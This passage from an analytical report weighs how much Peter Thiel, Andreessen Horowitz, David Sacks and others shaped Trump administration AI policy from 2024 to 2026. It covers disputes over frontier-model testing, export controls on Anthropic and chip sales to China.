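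The Republican Party then put the promise in its 2024 platform, pledging to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform committee approved the text on 8 July, a week before Trump chose Vance as his running mate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in its *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the pledge was "an unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy by executive order.

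Trump would therefore almost certainly have revoked the order without Thiel. But the platform proposed little to replace it beyond support for AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It foreshadowed the attack on ideological bias, but not the proposals on state laws, data centres or model testing. Officials developed those proposals after the election, so the choice of personnel could matter more to them.

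### Andreessen Horowitz and the industry lobby

There is stronger evidence that Andreessen Horowitz, which Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz, shaped the details than that Thiel did. Its founders endorsed Trump in July 2024. Fortune reported that on a podcast explaining their decision, Horowitz read out the platform's pledge on Biden's order, said it "sounds like a good plan to me" and added that they had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. Nothing comparable to that direct discussion of AI policy is on record for Thiel. Trump had made the promise months earlier, though, so the dinner does not show that the founders gave him the idea.

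Andreessen also gave money in 2024, when Thiel did not. The Revolving Door Project lists $4.5 million to a super PAC backing Trump, $844,600 to a joint fundraising committee and, in spring 2025, $3 million to another pro-Trump group. After the election Andreessen said he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago helping with appointments and policy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), citing The New York Times, reported that he and other technology leaders were interviewing candidates for senior posts at the Pentagon, the State Department and the health department.

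Krishnan was one of two former Andreessen Horowitz partners who got important jobs. The other, Scott Kupor, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. The day after the inauguration, Fortune (2025) concluded that, Sacks aside, this was "the Andreessen Horowitz White House in some ways". It added that perhaps no one's influence was clearer than Thiel's, and cited Kratsios. Both remarks are fair as descriptions of who got jobs.

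The firm's later influence is much better documented. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), citing current and former officials, reports that when top White House officials consider moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans, their first outside call is regularly to the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune. One former official reportedly said that McCune has veto power over AI proposals. That strong claim rests on a single unnamed source, but several sources support the more modest claim about phone calls.

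According to the Revolving Door Project's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the firm also helped influence the contents of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. A month before Trump signed it, Andreessen wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". If the report is right, the firm came close to directing policy, because it sought a particular measure and got at least some of what it wanted.

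Other companies lobbied too. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against it shows the limits of this lobbying, at least in Congress. In 2025 the moratorium's backers started a super PAC, Leading the Future, to support friendly candidates, and Andreessen and his firm have since given it a total of $75 million.

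This lobbying did not depend on Thiel. Andreessen could reach Trump himself, had a former partner in the White House and, like Thiel, had reportedly put money into Vance's fund. Defenders of the Thiel explanation could reply that the administration was receptive to industry lobbyists because Thiel's former associates worked there. That may be true of Kratsios, but Thiel's contribution would then have been to help place an official who was receptive to other people's requests.

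### China and DeepSeek

Every supporter of the new policy could cite competition with China as an argument for it. In 2024, two years before Thiel accused the pope of helping the Chinese, Andreessen warned that "onerous regulations" would hold the United States back while China pressed ahead. OpenAI's Lehane has argued for light regulation on the same grounds.

The argument gained force when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models at what seemed a much lower cost, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. But Trump revoked Biden's order on the day of the release and signed his replacement three days later, before the shares fell, so DeepSeek cannot explain either order. It may well explain some of the urgency in Vance's February speech and in the Action Plan.

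Competition with China would have put pressure on any president, with or without Thiel, but it does not explain why Trump chose deregulation. Biden also wanted to stay ahead of China, and he concluded that the government needed to know what the most powerful models could do and whether their developers could keep them from being stolen. To see deregulation as the way to compete, officials also had to believe that rules were slowing American companies down. Vance, Sacks and Kratsios believed that, and so did most of the industry.

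### Trump's preference for deregulation

The AI policy may simply be part of a general push for deregulation. The 2024 platform put "Slashing Regulations" first among the five pillars of its economic agenda, and AI got much the same treatment as oil, gas and cryptocurrency. Trump showed little interest in the details. He mentioned AI once in his 92-minute speech to the Republican convention, to say that it would need twice the country's current supply of electricity. He had discussed AI's need for power with a group of venture capitalists on a podcast a month earlier, so he evidently took up ideas about AI from investors, but Thiel was not one of them.

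This explanation accounts well for the overall direction of policy. A different vice president might have given a milder speech in Paris, but would have served the same president on the same platform. Trump also regulated AI lightly from 2019, but Kratsios led that work, so it is not clear evidence that Trump would have done the same in 2025 without Thiel. It may partly reflect Thiel's placement of Kratsios in 2017.

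Most Republican technology advisers would probably have recommended deregulating AI. The case for Thiel's influence is therefore stronger on smaller questions, such as how firmly the administration rejected international governance of AI, than on the decision to deregulate.

### Private advice and public silence

Neither Vance nor the second-term White House appears to have said publicly how much influence Thiel has on AI policy. Vance has credited Thiel with changing the course of his career, but not his views on AI. In 2020, when BuzzFeed News asked about Thiel's lack of involvement, a senior White House official praised him as a "long and dedicated supporter of the president" but did not answer the question. Thiel's own comments have been about money. He told Mathews that he was not convinced it mattered much in presidential politics.

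In *Peter Thiel and the Triumph of the Counter-Elites*, Weiss (2024) wrote that Thiel had taken a step back from politics, "at least publicly". He still had plenty of private opportunities to give advice. On the eve of the inauguration, he held a party at his Washington mansion, and the guests included Vance, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Space War. Conversations at a party leave no official record, and Thiel can call Vance directly instead of hiring a lobbyist.

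The lack of any record that Thiel asked for a particular AI policy in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that he did not, and no evidence that he did. Reporters found officials willing to describe Andreessen Horowitz's calls but no one who described similar calls from Thiel, which carries some weight. But this comparison slightly overstates the case against Thiel's influence, because Andreessen Horowitz employs lobbyists and must disclose what it spends on them ($6.24 million from 2023 to 2025 on AI, digital assets and other issues), while a private conversation between old friends requires no filing.

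## Who prevailed in later disputes over AI policy

Vance, Sacks and Kratsios broadly agreed about AI in 2025, so that year provides little evidence of whose advice Trump followed when his advisers disagreed. In 2026 the administration split over how to handle more dangerous models, and officials told reporters who had called the president and when.

### The order on testing frontier models

The split began with Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It found some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and shared it with roughly 50 companies. When Anthropic proposed raising that number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer.

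Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order would have let developers volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

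Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it", according to an official quoted by Lawfare. Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March but attended briefings on the order in the week of the planned signing, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. He argued to Trump that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make the testing compulsory.

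Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made similar calls. Semafor reports that the industry's push worked because it appealed to accelerationists inside the government, including officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff.

The calls probably changed the outcome that day, since Trump had been hours from signing, but he may not have needed much convincing. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

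Neither Kahn's account nor Basu's later *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026) mentions Thiel. All three callers have ties to him, Sacks and Musk through PayPal and Zuckerberg through Thiel's early investment in Facebook, which gives some support to the claim that Thiel's network stopped the order. But Musk and Zuckerberg were both developing advanced models that the government would have tested, and each of the three could reach Trump without help. The calls are a clear case of Sacks directing policy, and there is no sign that Thiel asked him to make his.

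Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. It gives the government up to 30 days of access to a developer's model instead of 90, and participation is still voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places the 30 days before broader release, while the law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* places them before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it.

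The order left most of the details to agencies, which had until 1 August to design the framework, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

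Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gave no specifics on safety testing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, takes the order more seriously. It points to classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. This slightly overstates the change, because Google, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI had already agreed in May to give CAISI early access to their models.

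Basu attributes the weakening to Sacks and industry leaders, who had warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI. They did not get everything they wanted, because a review process survived, but the populist wing of Trump's coalition got less. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had asked him in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before their release. Under the June order, companies can decline the tests, and the government has no power to approve or reject a model.

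### Vance after Mythos

Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025, but he was later among the first senior officials to take the AI model Mythos seriously. In April 2026, after a White House briefing on Mythos, he held a call with Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Google and Microsoft. "We all need to work together on this," he told them, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

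Vance's position changed, though perhaps less than it appears. He had said in Paris that he was not dismissing every safety concern, and asking companies to cooperate against hackers is much less than asking for a law. A month after the call, some of Vance's own staff sided with Sacks's camp, so if Vance wanted a formal review of new models, he had not convinced them.

He also had political reasons to avoid choosing a side. Technology investors such as Sacks and Musk had pressed Trump to make him vice president, as had the populist broadcaster Tucker Carlson. By 2026 the investors and the populists wanted opposite things from AI policy. Republican voters were closer to the populists. In a poll that Kahn cites, 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block any that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute,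 which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how Vance's thinking might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine he was not surprised, because no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force. Vance had promised in Paris that AI would create jobs for American workers, so the lack of a plan was a gap in his original position too.

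There is new evidence that Thiel shaped Vance's religious beliefs. In his 2026 memoir *Communion*, Vance credits Thiel as a major figure in his conversion to Catholicism, the National Catholic Reporter notes. He calls Thiel "possibly the smartest person I'd ever met". Daniel Rober, a Catholic studies scholar, told the paper that Thiel's influence on Catholics such as Vance was more worrying than Thiel's own thought. On AI, however, a security briefing about a particular model moved Vance away from Thiel in April. Thiel was lecturing that spring on regulation as a path to tyranny.

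### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its insistence on safety guardrails in its government contracts. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove the company from military work, but other parts of the government, including the NSA, kept using its models.

In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios reports that Amazon had raised concerns with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, about safety issues at Anthropic. It does not mention any role for Thiel, Vance or Kratsios. A senior official said of Lutnick, "He's fixing a problem." Within about a week Lutnick was leading talks on the sidelines of the G7 summit about expanding access to advanced models.

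Sacks won the argument about the May order, but that didn't settle how the government would treat models that alarmed officials. He had opposed voluntary testing because it might turn into licensing. According to Axios, Lutnick's letter effectively created a licensing regime anyway, one that could reach other companies. The letter came within weeks of the cancelled signing and lacked the agreed procedure that the order would have provided.

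Executives at frontier AI companies soon complained to Politico that the administration's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They now wanted formal rules. Their complaint is partly self-interested, but the government had treated companies unevenly. In May, Kahn noted that OpenAI had a model almost as capable as Mythos, and that the government had not scrutinised OpenAI's plans to widen access as closely.

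Thiel had a financial interest in Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reports that his firm, Founders Fund, was one of five investors that co-led the company's $30 billion funding round in February, behind the two lead investors. The administration's attack on Anthropic four months later is some evidence that it was not serving Thiel's portfolio, though Founders Fund has also backed companies owned by Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic.

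Thiel also does not appear to have defended Anthropic at his next big public appearance, the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June. Attention went to his attack on Pope Leo XIV, and the National Catholic Reporter's coverage of his remarks quotes nothing from him about Anthropic.

### Chips for China

Two parts of the accelerationist case conflicted in the dispute over selling Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. Sales bring American companies money and customers, but they also give China's AI developers more computing power. Platformer described Sacks as a vocal proponent of loosening the export controls and expected a push for tighter ones after he left his post.

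Thiel's recorded views suggest the opposite. While still on Facebook's board, he urged the government to press American companies to leave the Chinese market. He wanted to "call companies like Google out" for working on AI with China but not with the American military, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Peter Thiel Blasts Silicon Valley's 'Useful Idiots' for Selling Out to China*. He also complained that the big technology firms, including Facebook, did not think of themselves as really American, according to Fox News' *American 'woke companies' blamed for fueling China's rise*.

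Those remarks are several years old and are not about Nvidia, so Thiel's view of the chip sales remains unclear. He could dislike Google's research in China and still prefer that Chinese companies depend on American hardware. But on the plainest reading, Sacks took the opposite side from his old friend on a question both men consider vital, which is evidence against the idea that he was carrying out Thiel's wishes.

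Nvidia also did not need Thiel's network to be heard. In September its chief executive, Jensen Huang, interrupted a live interview to take a call from Trump.

### Who held power as the staff changed

By June the people who had designed the 2025 policy were leaving. Sacks had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs, and Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. That month Axios listed Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as running AI policy "for now". It also described a feud between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved.

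Vance and Kratsios, who have the strongest documented ties to Thiel, are both missing from the list. Their absence does not prove that they had no influence, and Vance's staff had helped to stop the May order. But it suggests that placing associates in the administration had given Thiel less influence over AI policy by 2026 than their number would imply. Baasch was the official who best represented continuity. He had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on federal preemption of state AI laws and was said to be "carrying the torch" for them.

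Bessent has a looser connection to Thiel. According to Lehmann's *The Banality of Peter Thiel's Evil* (2026), documents leaked to Wired list him as a member of Dialog, a private annual gathering that Thiel has hosted since 2006. Lehmann, a fierce critic of Thiel, sees the membership list as a sign of how far Thiel's ideas have reached into government, but the list also includes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Dialog also does not seem to have persuaded Bessent to leave the AI industry alone, since he led much of the government's response to Mythos. He shared Wiles's concern about what the model could do to banks, and she helped to reopen communication with Anthropic.

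Supporters of oversight kept working through the summer. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported in September that senior officials met almost daily to plan possible guardrails. That month a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly warned of catastrophe, and Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Musk backed Amodei.

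Trump sided with the accelerationists. When he called Huang during that interview, at a conference run by Sacks's podcast *All-In*, he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", and the audience cheered. He later wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September AI executives came to the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact. The 308-word pact commits them to follow safety protocols and monitor their own progress, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law".

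Sacks's own position had become harder to label. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says he backed the idea of a slowdown, but he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", which sounds more like a dare than an endorsement. If companies can slow down on their own, the government has no reason to force them to.

Trump chose a new AI czar from outside Thiel's circle of former employees. He announced the post in September, and Chamath Palihapitiya, a co-host of *All-In*, was among the people mentioned for it. On 4 October Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton leads a "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The other members Trump announced were Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission,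 Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the former Andreessen Horowitz partner who runs the federal personnel office, but not Kratsios. Clayton had called AI a national security issue but rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on.

In closed-door talks in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October, Thiel accused Barack Obama and the pope of exploiting AI's unpopularity, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). He also said that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk, had "brainwashed" many people in the field. By then Trump's policy was close to what Thiel wanted, and further from what the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for. But Trump had made his "hoax" remark two weeks before the first Nashville talk, and he defended his policy by citing China and the economy. The people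 he was known to listen to were Sacks, Huang and other technology executives.

The midterm elections in November weakened the accelerationists' position. Basu reports that Sacks had endorsed an operation with more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher rules. Democrats nevertheless won sweeping victories, and the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*).

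On 6 November, the same day as Rowe's report, Trump announced that Wiles was leaving as chief of staff for a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). For eight months she had coordinated the departments competing over AI. Even with Clayton as AI czar, her move left what The Information called a "void" in AI and cyber policy, which the White House was trying to fill.
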